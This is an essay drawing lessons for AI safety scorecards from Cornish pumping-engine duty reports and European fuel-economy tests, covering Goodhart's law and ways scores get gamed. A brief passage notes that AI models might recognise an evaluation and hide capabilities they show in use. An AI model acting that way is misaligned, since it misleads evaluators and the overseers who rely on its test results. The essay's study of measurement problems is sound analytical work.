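# Lessons from engineering performance metrics for public AI safety scorecards

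## What a public performance score does, and how it can mislead

A public performance score is a published number or grade that lets outsiders compare rival products on the same terms. From 1811, for example, mine owners in Cornwall could compare steam pumping engines by their "duty", the work an engine did per bushel of coal. Several organisations now publish comparisons of the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and older scores such as duty are some of the best evidence on how a public comparison changes what engineers build.

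Most of these comparisons concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could cause and how likely that harm is. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, sorts safety evaluations by the property they test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers push it to its limits, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do by default. Control evaluations measure whether safeguards still hold when the model works against them.

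A scorecard is a published comparison of named products or companies on stated measures. There are two kinds of AI safety scorecard. In one, graders assess a company's practices, such as whether it has a published safety policy or lets outsiders test its models before release, and they work mainly from documents and the company's own answers. In the other, testers give several models the same tasks and count how often each does something harmful. The two can disagree, because a company with excellent written policies can release a model that behaves badly, and a company with no plan for handling failures can release one that does well in tests. They also have different weaknesses. For example, a company can raise its grade for practices by publishing a document that nobody in the company follows.

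### How a score can lead to better products

Most people cannot judge the safety of a car or an AI model by looking at it, and often not by using it either. A trusted score helps them choose, which gives the maker a reason to improve. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI test scores also reach investors, regulators and journalists, whose decisions in turn affect the developers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption. This is some evidence that scores influence buyers, but better models would probably attract more customers even if nobody ranked them.

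Engineers also compete for reputation, so a ranking that their peers read can motivate them even when no sale depends on it. A shared ranking leads them to compete on the same measures. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of rival developers and finds that, other things equal, weighting one capability more heavily makes improving it more valuable to all of them. Whoever sets the weights therefore has some influence over what developers build.

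The third effect is that engineers can learn which designs work, because everyone measures in the same way. Grey and Segerie cite MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits that researchers released in 1998. Its makers had centred every digit, scaled all of them to one size, and taken the training and test digits from different writers. If one team then reported 95% accuracy and another 98%, the difference came from their methods and not from their pictures. For this to help anyone else, the winners have to publish their designs along with their scores, because competitors can't learn from a rank alone why another team is ahead.

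### Score, quality and test-specific gain

All three effects do good only if the score rises for the right reason. A simple model separates the reasons:

score = true quality + test-specific gain

True quality is what the reader of the score cares about, such as how rarely an AI model helps a criminal in ordinary use. Test-specific gain is the part of the score that would disappear if someone measured the same product in a different but equally sensible way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a version of this equation with an extra term for random error, which grows as a test gets worse at telling models apart.

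Under this model, if two developers each gain 10 points from the quirks of a test, both scores are too high but the ranking is still right. The ranking goes wrong only when the gains differ by enough to outweigh the difference in quality. So the same scorecard can help a buyer choose between two products but mislead a regulator who wants to know whether either is safe enough.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) explains when people with limited effort will work on quality and when they will work on the test. Its example is a student who can study or cheat, and the same reasoning applies easily to a developer with ten weeks before a safety test. Suppose a week of real safety work adds 2 points to the score, all from real improvement, while a week of tuning to the test's known questions adds 3 points without improving safety. A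 developer who cares only about the score will tune for all ten weeks, earning 30 points instead of 20 and leaving the product no safer than before.

Small changes in the setting reverse the choice:

| Setting | Points from ten weeks of real work | Points from ten weeks of tuning | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with known questions | 20 | 30 | Tuning |
| One test with unseen questions, which halve the return on tuning | 20 | 15 | Real work |
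| One test with known questions, plus customers who notice real safety and whose custom is worth 2 extra points a week | 40 | 30 | Real work |
| Two tests added together, each needing its own tuning | 40 | 30 | Real work |
| The same two tests, but tuning brings 5 points a week | 40 | 50 | Tuning |

With two tests, real work raises the total score more than tuning to one test does, because it improves both scores at once. This is true even though tuning raises the score on either test more than real work does. But if one test carries more than two-thirds of the total weight, tuning to that test raises the total more.

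Once tuning brings 5 points a week, no choice of weights will get the developer to do real work. Ten weeks of real work would add 20 points on each test. The developer can get the same gains by tuning for each test for four weeks, which leaves two weeks to push the scores higher. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this situation the developer will do no real work under any scoring rule that rewards higher results, so the only remedy is to change the tests.

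The balance between real work and tuning can also shift over time. If easy engineering fixes add 4 points a week at first and harder ones add 2 later, the same developer facing the same test will start with real work and end with tuning. Real work raises the score only where engineers know how to make progress. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which models how a laboratory responds to a benchmark (a standardised test for comparing AI systems), concludes that test items should track something of social value and be improvable. If they are not improvable, developers can raise their scores only by tuning.

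Unseen questions work as a remedy in the table. Dave and colleagues tried them in a richer setting, a computer simulation with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, funders, a regulator and the media. Keeping a benchmark's questions and weights private narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. This is weak evidence about the real world, because the researchers built a mismatch between what the tests reward and what customers need into the simulation, and they offer its results as hypotheses. The simulation does suggest why secrecy might not be enough, since hidden questions can still test the wrong thing.

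### Work that nobody measures

A score can do damage even if nobody tunes to the test. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in a paper on employment contracts, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They start with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but measure curiosity and creative thinking badly. Teachers who earn more for test results will spend more time on basic skills, which leaves less time for encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

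Holmström and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's care and attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and will divide those hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor moves all of the effort to speed, because only hours spent on speed earn extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom prove that, among contracts in which pay is a linear function of measured performance, the owner does best with a fixed wage and no bonus.

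The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same attention. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher skills, rewarding the first also helps the second. Whether rewarding measured AI safety work also helps unmeasured work is an open question, and the answer probably varies by measure. A team that gets better at finding harmful behaviour in general will improve things that no scorecard covers, but a team that trains a model to refuse a fixed list of requests may not.

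The publisher of a scorecard also has fewer options than an employer. An employer can pay a fixed wage regardless of measured performance, but a publisher can't stop the market from rewarding a high rank. The publisher controls the choice of measures, their weights, and how finely the results distinguish between companies.

### Goodhart's law

People usually call this family of problems Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The idea came from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by the growth of a particular measure of money, chosen because it had moved steadily with national income and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. In a paper for a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist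 Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted in 2018, he describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities. It is stronger than Goodhart's own statement, which described a tendency, and the mathematics supports his more cautious version. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed, especially on how common very large gaps are. They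 distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure ever higher stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Very large gaps favour the strong form. On a scorecard, that would mean a few entrants with enormous test-specific gains taking the top places.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified. The measure may be an imperfect proxy for the goal, so that top scores partly reflect luck. Its relation to the goal may change at extreme values. The measure and the goal may have moved together without one causing the other, so that raising the measure does not change the goal. Only the fourth mechanism involves people deliberately gaming the measure.

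### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming means raising a score without an equal improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. Developers can game a score by choosing what they submit, tuning a system to the test, having it behave differently when it detects a test, or shifting harm to areas nobody measures. A defence against one of these methods often does not stop the others.

Developers can inflate a score by testing several versions of a product and publishing only the best result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and the test's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten results will, on average, be about 15 points above the true quality. Publishing only that result is misleading even if the developer reports it accurately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models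 by users' votes. An undisclosed policy let a few favoured companies test many variants in private and release only the best.

Tuning to the test means changing the product so that it does better on the test's particular items or conditions than elsewhere. In AI, the crudest form is training a model on the test questions, which can also happen by accident when the questions are on the web. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which developers select training examples that closely resemble the test. It is uncertain how common deliberate tuning is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of model ability from benchmarks that leading AI companies publicly report with estimates from benchmarks they do not, and found no statistically significant sign that developers optimise for the ones they report. The comparison could easily miss gains common to both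 groups, such as those from accidental training on test questions. The standard defence is a held-out test, whose items the developer has not seen. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind kept some safety prompts from the team developing Gemini for this reason.

Detecting the test is different, because the product behaves well during the test and reverts afterwards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. A held-out test does not prevent this if the product can recognise the setting without having seen the questions. With AI, an engineer may not need to build in the detection. Grey and Segerie warn that models might recognise an evaluation and hide capabilities they would show in use.

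Shifting harm is the multitask problem from the side of the company under test. The measured harm really does fall, but another harm rises. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2024 that many safety evaluations covered only models that work with text. A developer could raise its score on such a test by moving safety staff from images to text, and harm from images would rise without affecting the score. A company may do this without meaning to deceive anyone. Repeating the test more carefully will not reveal the shift. Detecting it requires either a wider test or a record of the harm people suffer in ordinary use.

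## The duty of Cornish pumping engines, 1811 to 1904

Cornwall, in the south-west of England, had rich copper and tin mines that kept flooding. From 1811 to 1904 a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, listed the duty of the steam engines that drained them. In its first three decades the average duty more than doubled, and the best engines improved even faster. It is less clear how much of this improvement the reports caused, and some engineers elsewhere did not believe the figures.

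### Why the mines measured fuel

Cornwall had no coal, so ships brought it from South Wales. In *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), William Pole partly blamed a heavy tax on sea-borne coal for its high price at the start of the eighteenth century.

Early steam engines burned a great deal of coal. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which dates from 1712, filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it, so that the steam condensed and the air outside pushed the piston down. Fresh steam then had to reheat the cylinder for the next stroke. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot.

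Watt introduced duty as a way to compare engines. A duty of 7 million means one bushel of coal did as much work as lifting 7 million pounds of water one foot. Two older engines at the Poldice mine reached about 7 million in a 1778 test, according to Pole, while Watt's improved engines averaged 17 to 20 million.

Duty mattered to the mines because of how Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged for their engine. Each year, a mine paid them one-third of the money it saved on coal by not using a Newcomen engine (Nuvolari, 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). Working out the bill meant estimating how much coal a Newcomen engine would have burned doing the same work. The owners came to resent the arrangement. Payments were highest in winter, when the engines pumped most and the mines produced least, and Boulton and Watt refused to license local engineers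 who wanted to improve the design. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, and the dispute ended in 1799, when the courts upheld the patent.

The quarrel gave an early example of how much a few doubtful figures can change an average. In 1798 a committee of five settled a disagreement about performance by collecting figures for 23 engines. Pole gives their average duty as 15.8 million, leaving out two engines whose figures people at the time thought were wrong. *Life of Richard Trevithick*, a biography of the Cornish engineer by his son Francis, quotes about 17 million, which is the average of the same list with those two engines included.

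The engine with the highest undisputed duty on the list reached 27.5 million. Watt visited it, pronounced it perfect and reportedly said that no further improvement could be expected.

The patent expired in 1800, and Boulton and Watt left the county. The owners, who no longer had to pay the royalty, neglected the engines, and Pole describes a "great deterioration" in their performance.

### How the reports worked

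In 1811 a group of mine captains (managers) decided to publish the performance of their engines every month. They wanted to spread good designs quickly and encourage competition between the engineers in charge of different engines. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected captain, as the first reporter. He died the following year, but his family carried on the work for most of the century.

Each report named the engine, its mine and its engineer, and gave the dimensions of the engine and pumps, the coal burned, the number of strokes and the duty. The formula was simple:

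duty = weight of water per stroke × length of pump stroke × number of strokes ÷ bushels of coal

The reporter fitted each engine with a counter that recorded its strokes, locked it and kept the key. Joseph Bramah, who designed the lock, had offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it, a prize nobody won until 1851. The reporter took the coal figures from the mine's accounts. He calculated the weight of the water from the size of the pumps instead of measuring it, and worked out the length of the pump stroke from the movement of the piston.

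A reader's letter of October 1829, The Spectator's *Steam-Engines in Cornwall*, reproduces some of the returns for September 1828. An engine called Woolf's, at Consolidated Mines, raised 70,793 pounds of water by 7.5 feet at each stroke. It made 309,270 strokes in the month and burned 2,680 bushels of coal. Its duty was therefore:

70,793 × 7.5 × 309,270 ÷ 2,680 = 61,270,945

To compare this with a modern engine, we need to know how much a bushel of coal weighed, and sources give different figures. Nuvolari gives 84 pounds, the usual figure for coal from Newcastle, but Welsh coal was heavier. Thomas Lean, one of Joel's sons, weighed bushels at 31 Cornish mines in 1831 and found an average of 92.4 pounds. From 1835 the reports used an assumed weight of 94 pounds.

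Pole's arithmetic also suggests a bushel of 94 pounds. He equated a duty of about 37 million with burning 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. One horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, so such an engine did 396,000 foot-pounds of work per pound of coal. At that rate, the duty is 37.2 million with a 94-pound bushel and 33.3 million with an 84-pound bushel.

At 94 pounds to the bushel, an engine with a duty of 100 million did about 1.06 million foot-pounds of work per pound of coal. A pound of good steam coal holds about 14,000 British thermal units of heat, or 10.9 million foot-pounds. The engine therefore converted about 10% of the coal's energy into the work of lifting water. With an 84-pound bushel, the figure would be 11%.

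Some owners wanted the figures more often than once a month. The mathematician Charles Babbage described a large mine that measured its engines every day and posted the results at a fixed hour, and the engine-men waited to see them. Without daily figures, a blocked boiler flue might have wasted coal for two or three weeks before anyone noticed. Several mines set a target duty for each engine and paid a bonus, known as "million-money", for beating it.

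### How much the engines improved

In 1839 Thomas Lean and his brother published the yearly figures. A selection shows the pattern:

| Year | Engines reported | Average duty (millions) | Duty of best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1817 | 35 | 26.5 | 41.6 |
| 1821 | 45 | 28.2 | 42.8 |
| 1825 | 56 | 32.0 | 45.4 |
| 1828 | 57 | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1834 | 52 | 47.8 | 90.9 |
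| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

Pole, quoted by Nuvolari, reported that after 1821 the duty of the average engine rose from 28 million to above 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. His starting figure for the best engines is a little higher than the Leans' yearly one. He attributed the gains to many small changes. Engineers raised the steam pressure and shut off the steam earlier in each stroke, leaving it to expand and push the piston the rest of the way. They also enlarged the boilers, improved the pumps and took great care to prevent heat loss. The changes came so gradually that Pole found it hard to say who had made each one.

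In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari dates the rapid growth in duty to the years from 1811 to about 1846, after which the engineers ran into diminishing returns. Average duty then declined slowly for decades.

### Why rival engineers shared their results

Nuvolari regards Cornwall as a case of "collective invention", a term the economist Robert Allen introduced in 1983 for industries in which competing firms freely share technical information. Allen had studied ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. When a firm built a blast furnace of a new design that proved cheaper to run, rivals learned its dimensions and costs. The next firm to build could take the change a little further.

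Nuvolari identifies three conditions that made this work in Cornwall. The first was that no theory was good enough to design an engine from. Performance depended on the boiler, the steam pressure, the pumps and much else, so engineers could do no better than make small changes to designs that had already done well. Pooling everyone's experience helped them find improvements much faster.

The second condition was that investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district, whichever mine came first. More efficient pumping also made Cornish ore deposits as a whole more valuable.

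The third was that the engineers worked independently. A mine captain hired an engineer to design a particular engine and supervise its construction. The reports made pumping cheaper for the mine owners, and a published record of high duty helped an engineer win the next job. The mine owner John Taylor wrote in 1830 that nobody who had improved the engines since Boulton and Watt had earned money from the improvements themselves, and that it was only fair to give them the credit.

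Engineers seem to have earned their reputations more from record duties than from consistently good work. Until 1848, engineers with a higher best duty tended to have more engines in the reports, but engineers with a higher average duty did not. The best-known engineers' averages were mostly close to everyone else's. This may have benefited the mines as a whole, because ambitious engineers took risks with new designs and more cautious ones copied those that worked.

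Patents provide some further evidence of sharing. In Nuvolari's count, Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38% between 1698 and 1812 (including those that the Cornish engineer Arthur Woolf took out while working in London) to 0.89% between 1813 and 1852. These percentages exaggerate the change, because the number of Cornish patents fell only from 12 to 9, and the second period was much shorter. Patents from everywhere else rose from 116 to 998. Cornish engineers kept patenting, but they barely took part in the national boom while they were building the most efficient pumping engines in the country.

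The mine owners' dislike of patents gave engineers a reason not to patent their designs. Woolf patented an engine in 1804 that expanded the steam in two cylinders, one after the other. When he offered it to the Cornish mines for a share of the fuel saved, most waited for the patent to expire. He did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823. In 1841 the engineer James Sims patented another two-cylinder design, and the first one built became the second-best engine in the reports. Other engineers and owners still avoided it, since in this setting a high score helped a design spread only if people were free to copy it.

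### Whether the reports caused the improvement

The reports began at almost the same time as high-pressure steam reached the mines, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the reports caused the later gains in duty. Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type in 1812 and let others copy it. His son's biography of him attributes the later gains to high-pressure steam and the boilers that could hold it.

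The first few years help to separate the two causes, because most engines still used low-pressure steam. Average duty rose only from 19.3 million in 1812 to 20.5 million in 1815. It had been 19.6 million in 1793, so the reports had at most brought the engines back to the standard of Watt's time. However, new engines kept joining the list and may have held the average down. The Stray Park engine, a Boulton and Watt machine that the reporter followed from the start, did much better. Its duty rose from 16 million in 1811 to 32 million about three years later. Because the engine used low-pressure steam, better care can probably explain the rise, but this is a single engine that a writer picked out as a success.

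The historian Donald Cardwell estimated how much of the later improvement came from higher pressure, using the example of an engine at the Fowey Consols mine that achieved a duty of 125 million in a trial. Its steam reached about 148°C and condensed at perhaps 15°C. A perfect engine working between those temperatures would turn 31.5% of the heat into work, compared with 22.8% for one using steam at 100°C, as Watt's did. That is a gain of about 40%, but the Fowey Consols engine achieved more than four times the duty of Watt's best. Cardwell concluded that small improvements had mattered more than pressure. His method probably underestimates the effect of pressure, because letting steam expand saves much fuel only if the steam starts at high pressure.

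The spread of one cheap improvement is the clearest sign that the reports themselves helped. In the mid-1820s Samuel Grose insulated the cylinder, pipes and boiler of an engine at Wheal Hope, and its duty rose above 60 million. He did the same at Wheal Towan, where duty passed 80 million. Woolf, his main competitor, adopted the insulation at Consolidated Mines in 1827, and Pole records that it was soon in general use throughout the county. Grose had not patented it, and any captain could see the increase in the monthly tables and find out which engine to visit.

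Engineers also used the figures to settle arguments about design. In 1825 Taylor ordered two engines for the Wheal Alfred mine, one with a single cylinder and one with Woolf's two-cylinder design, to find out which was better. Both achieved a duty of about 42 million. The single-cylinder engine cost less to build and maintain, so it became the standard. The Leans compared many engines and noticed that duty rose with cylinder diameter up to 80 inches and then fell.

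An expanding industry made all of this easier. Duty grew fastest while copper mining was booming, and it declined as mining did. New mines needed new engines, and each new engine gave engineers a chance to experiment. The reports did not cause the boom, but without them much of what engineers learned at one mine might not have reached the others.

Expensive coal is another possible cause. It explains why Cornish owners cared more about fuel than mill owners did in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, but not why Cornwall also moved ahead of London. Coal cost more in London than in Cornwall, and London's waterworks also used engines for pumping, but none installed a high-pressure Cornish engine until 1838. In Cornwall itself, duty kept rising while coal became cheaper.

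Coal was also expensive in France, and by one estimate French manufacturers had installed about 300 of Woolf's engines by 1824, so a good design can spread without local reports. However, a French scientific journal was reprinting the Cornish figures in the 1810s. The evidence suggests that expensive coal gave the Cornish mines a reason to experiment and the boom gave them the opportunity. The reports probably helped the mines benefit from the experiments sooner by showing everyone which had worked.

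### Doubts about the figures

Many engineers outside Cornwall thought the figures were too high to be true. In 1838 G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He based this limit on the theory that heat was a fluid called caloric, and complained that the Cornish claims were "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". A year later Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, called them "gross exaggerations". Nuvolari quotes both men. Even Richard Trevithick had written to a friend in December 1828 that something about the best engines' duty "as yet has not been accounted for".

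Palmer's objection fails because his theory of heat was wrong. In modern terms, a duty of 44 million is an efficiency of about 4%, far below the 31.5% limit for the temperatures in Cardwell's example. Armstrong's charge was about honesty and measurement, so answering it required evidence.

The Cornish answered partly with public trials, in which independent observers checked the water, strokes and coal, usually for a day or two. Pole lists the first trial in 1815, followed by trials of Woolf's engine at Consolidated Mines in 1827, the Wheal Towan engine in 1828 and the Fowey Consols engine in 1834, though other accounts place the last in 1835. The trials showed that very high duties were possible, but they were a poor guide to ordinary performance because engineers could prepare for them. At Wheal Abraham in 1818, Woolf's engine reached 65 million in a three-day trial, using the best Welsh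 coal and steam at 65 pounds per square inch instead of its normal 40 to 45. The year's best engine averaged only 39 million. The Fowey Consols engine reached 125 million in its trial, about a third more than the best yearly average of the time.

A contract in London tested the claims over a longer period. In 1838 the East London Waterworks agreed to buy a second-hand Cornish engine for £7,600, provided it kept up a duty of 90 million for twelve months. The seller had to pay a penalty if the engine fell short, so agreeing to these terms suggests that the seller did not think the Cornish figures were invented.

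Coal bills were another check on the reported duty. John Lean, another of Joel's sons, reported that the Dolcoath mine had spent about £11,200 on coal in 1811 and £4,600 in 1823, although it was using more steam engines and the price of coal had fallen only slightly. Taylor also found that the savings in his mines' account books matched the reports. Both men wanted people to trust the figures, but a mine's accounts recorded money that its owners had paid.

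The reported duty was nevertheless somewhat too high. The formula assumed full pumps, so it counted water that had leaked away or never entered them. Engineers measured the water directly in three experiments and found 4%, 7.6% and 13.5% less than the formula implied. A test in 1839 found that the counter overstated the number of strokes by about 2.5%. The easiest way to cheat was to shorten the stroke, since the reporter credited the engine with a longer one. An experiment in 1816 found a difference of about 4%, and a later one found less than 1%.

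If one engine had suffered the largest error in each of these tests, its true duty would have been about 81% of the published figure. A reported 50 million would have been about 40 million, still roughly twice the published average for 1812. Most of these errors affected every engine in the same direction, so they distorted the rankings less than the absolute figures. Friction was a larger problem for the rankings because the formula ignored it, which put engines with long or slanting pump rods at a disadvantage.

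The reporter could also be biased. In September 1827, at the height of the contest between Grose and Woolf, Thomas and John Lean began to publish separate reports. John wrote the next month that a reporter must not be "intimidated by the menaces of self-interested men". The historian Bridget Howard suspects that Thomas had been favouring Woolf. The figures for the engines in John's report hardly changed between the four months before the split and the four months after. This is only weak evidence against bias, because Woolf's best engine stayed in Thomas's report. The trial at Wheal Alfred is more reassuring, because Woolf had strong reason to influence the figures there if he could, yet the result put an end to his own two-cylinder design.

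Disputes about the figures continued. In 1847 William Browne started a rival report, and the engineer William West, who was unhappy with his figures from the Leans, moved all his engines to it. The new report lasted until 1858. A second reporter can expose a biased one, but engineers who can choose their reporter may look for the one who gives them the best figures.

### What duty left out

Engineers who pursued a higher duty eventually damaged their engines. To save more fuel, they admitted steam at higher pressure for a shorter part of the stroke. By the early 1840s the pressure had reached about 50 pounds per square inch, and each opening of the valve gave the piston and pump rods a violent shock. Parts broke more often and wore out sooner, but duty did not include the cost of repairs.

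The mines corrected this themselves from the late 1840s, when engineers accepted a lower duty in return for engines that lasted longer. A local newspaper, the *West Briton*, remarked that any coal saved by raising duty above 70 million was "paid for at too dear price in the racking of the engine". The owners could judge this trade-off because they paid for both the coal and the repairs. Some of the later fall in average duty may therefore have been an improvement. Worse coal and a growing number of slanting mine shafts probably account for much of the rest.

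Participation was also voluntary. The reports covered about half of the 105 pumping engines in an 1834 census, 40% of 153 in 1838 and only 13% of 253 in 1864. All three censuses missed some engines. Large engines, which had the most fuel to save, were far more likely to appear in the reports. In 1834 the reports included all four of the largest engines but only 5 of the 16 with cylinders between 20 and 30 inches across. The published averages therefore give little information about the smaller engines.

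Pole complained that some owners had dropped out of the reports to save the reporter's small fee, and he predicted that duty would fall without the stimulus of publication. Duty did fall, but not necessarily for that reason. By then the standard design was well known, and an owner could copy it without paying to be in the reports. Mining also declined, leaving fewer new engines to learn from.

People feared that high-pressure boilers would explode. When Parliament took evidence on steam navigation, Thomas Lean testified that high-pressure engines were not dangerous. Partington's *An Historical and Descriptive Account of the Steam Engine* records him saying that every explosion in Cornwall so far had involved low-pressure steam. Figures compiled in 1870 support him, showing no boiler explosions in the Cornish mining district between 1831 and 1850, when duty was at its highest. Elsewhere in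 Britain, as high-pressure steam spread in the 1840s, some operators raised the pressure by putting bricks on the safety valves.

The absence of explosions suggests that competition for higher duty did not make them more likely. Mine owners had their own reasons to be careful, since a mine that lost a boiler also lost its pumps. Lean was skilled at measuring fuel but was not a reliable judge of boilers. In the same testimony, he recommended cast iron for boilers that needed great strength. After one of Trevithick's cast-iron boilers burst at Greenwich in 1803 and killed four people, Trevithick wrote that he would never again let the fire touch cast iron. Woolf's cast-iron boilers later proved liable to crack.

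Engineers in the textile districts several times suggested copying the Cornish reports. The closest they came was the Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1855 to give its members accurate reports on the safety and efficiency of their boilers. It followed the model of *Lean's Engine Reporter*, but Nuvolari notes that the results members could consult identified each firm only by a number unless it agreed to be named. The association attracted only a small portion of steam users. Anonymity may have been part of the reason, since firms could not win a reputation from the reports and had more trouble finding out whose boiler to copy. But Lancashire mill owners also had less to gain from such reports, because coal was cheap there and they lacked the shared ownership that gave Cornish investors an interest in one another's engines.

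## Fuel economy tests and the gap between laboratory and road

A car's official fuel consumption comes from a laboratory test lasting about half an hour or less, whereas a Cornish engine's duty was measured over a month of ordinary work. Laboratory testing makes the comparison fairer because every car follows the same schedule in similar conditions, but it also lets engineers build and prepare cars that do better in the test than on the road. In Europe, the difference between laboratory and road fuel consumption, known as the real-world gap, grew from less than 10% in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s.

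### How the test works

The car's wheels turn the rollers of a chassis dynamometer, roughly a treadmill for cars. A driver follows a test cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds, while technicians collect the exhaust. Nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves through the exhaust pipe, so they can calculate the fuel burned from the carbon dioxide (CO2) and other gases in the exhaust. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses a European Commission conversion in which a petrol car emits 22.78 grams of CO2 per kilometre for every litre it burns per 100 km. A car that uses 5.0 litres per 100 km therefore emits 114 grams per kilometre.

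The United States tests fuel economy with separate city and highway cycles, which date from the 1970s. In 2017, Europe began replacing the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

| Cycle | Duration (minutes) | Distance (km) | Average speed (km/h) | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US city (Federal Test Procedure, FTP) | 31 | 17.8 | 34 | 91 |
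| US highway | 13 | 16.5 | 78 | 96 |
| NEDC | 20 | 11.0 | 34 | 120 |
| WLTP | 30 | 23.3 | 47 | 131 |

The NEDC was very gentle. In its city section, the driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h.

A car on rollers does not push through any air, so engineers have to add the missing resistance. They measure it beforehand in a coast-down test. On a track, a driver takes the car up to speed, shifts into neutral and lets it roll while instruments record how quickly it slows. Force equals mass times deceleration, which gives the resistance at each speed. Engineers then fit a curve:

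resistance = a + b × speed + c × speed²

The first term comes mostly from the tyres and the last mostly from the air. The dynamometer applies this resistance in the laboratory.

Small changes to the car on the track can have a large effect on the resistance used in the laboratory test. Suppose a 1,500 kg car takes 8 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h, which implies a resistance of about 520 newtons at 100 km/h. If engineers tape over the gaps in the bodywork and overinflate the tyres, the car might take 9 seconds, which implies about 460 newtons. The laboratory test would then apply 11% less resistance at that speed than an ordinary car of the same model meets on the road.

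The result mattered mainly for advertisements and labels until 2007, when the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of the cars each company sold. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that no carmaker met the limit at the time, and that companies would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had changed nothing. The limit took effect in stages from 2012 to 2015. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also began to tax cars by their official emissions.

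### What the old European test allowed

Carmakers could lower an NEDC result in many ways without breaking the rules. They paid the facilities that ran the tests, and nothing expressly stopped them from submitting a modified car. Reynaert and Sallee list methods that press and industry accounts described, such as removing optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks.

Under the test rules, the dynamometer simulated a car's mass in steps of roughly 110 kg. A car with a reference mass of 1,421 kg was tested as if it weighed 1,470 kg, but removing one kilogram would reduce the simulated weight to 1,360 kg.

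The laboratory could be between 20 and 30°C, which is warmer than the conditions in which most Europeans drive, and a warm engine wastes less fuel. The car could start with a full battery and finish with a partly empty one, so some of the energy it used was not counted in the fuel figure. The company could then declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the measured value.

Other gains came from real technology that happened to suit the test. Cars stood still for almost a quarter of the NEDC, so a system that switches off the engine when the car stops saved a lot of fuel in the test. It also saves fuel in a traffic jam, but very little on a motorway. In the simple model of scores, part of that saving is true quality and part is test-specific gain. None of these methods needed a defeat device, a feature that weakens emission controls outside the test.

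### How large the gap became

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has published estimates of the European gap since 2012. Its original series combined many sources, including a British fuel-card company, German and Swedish car magazines, a Swiss car club and a Spanish website, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Auto Express' *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows* reports that the series covered over a million vehicles in eight countries and showed the gap rising from 9% in 2001 to a latest figure of 42% (39% for private cars and 45% for company cars).

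The ICCT's newest estimates are lower. Díaz and colleagues put the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% at its peak in 2016. Their long-run figures come only from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers, mostly private car owners, log their fuel and mileage. Both the new and the earlier estimates show the gap growing by 33 percentage points.

Drivers who log every tank of fuel are not typical, and they may drive more carefully than others. This matters less for the trend, as long as the same sort of people kept using the site.

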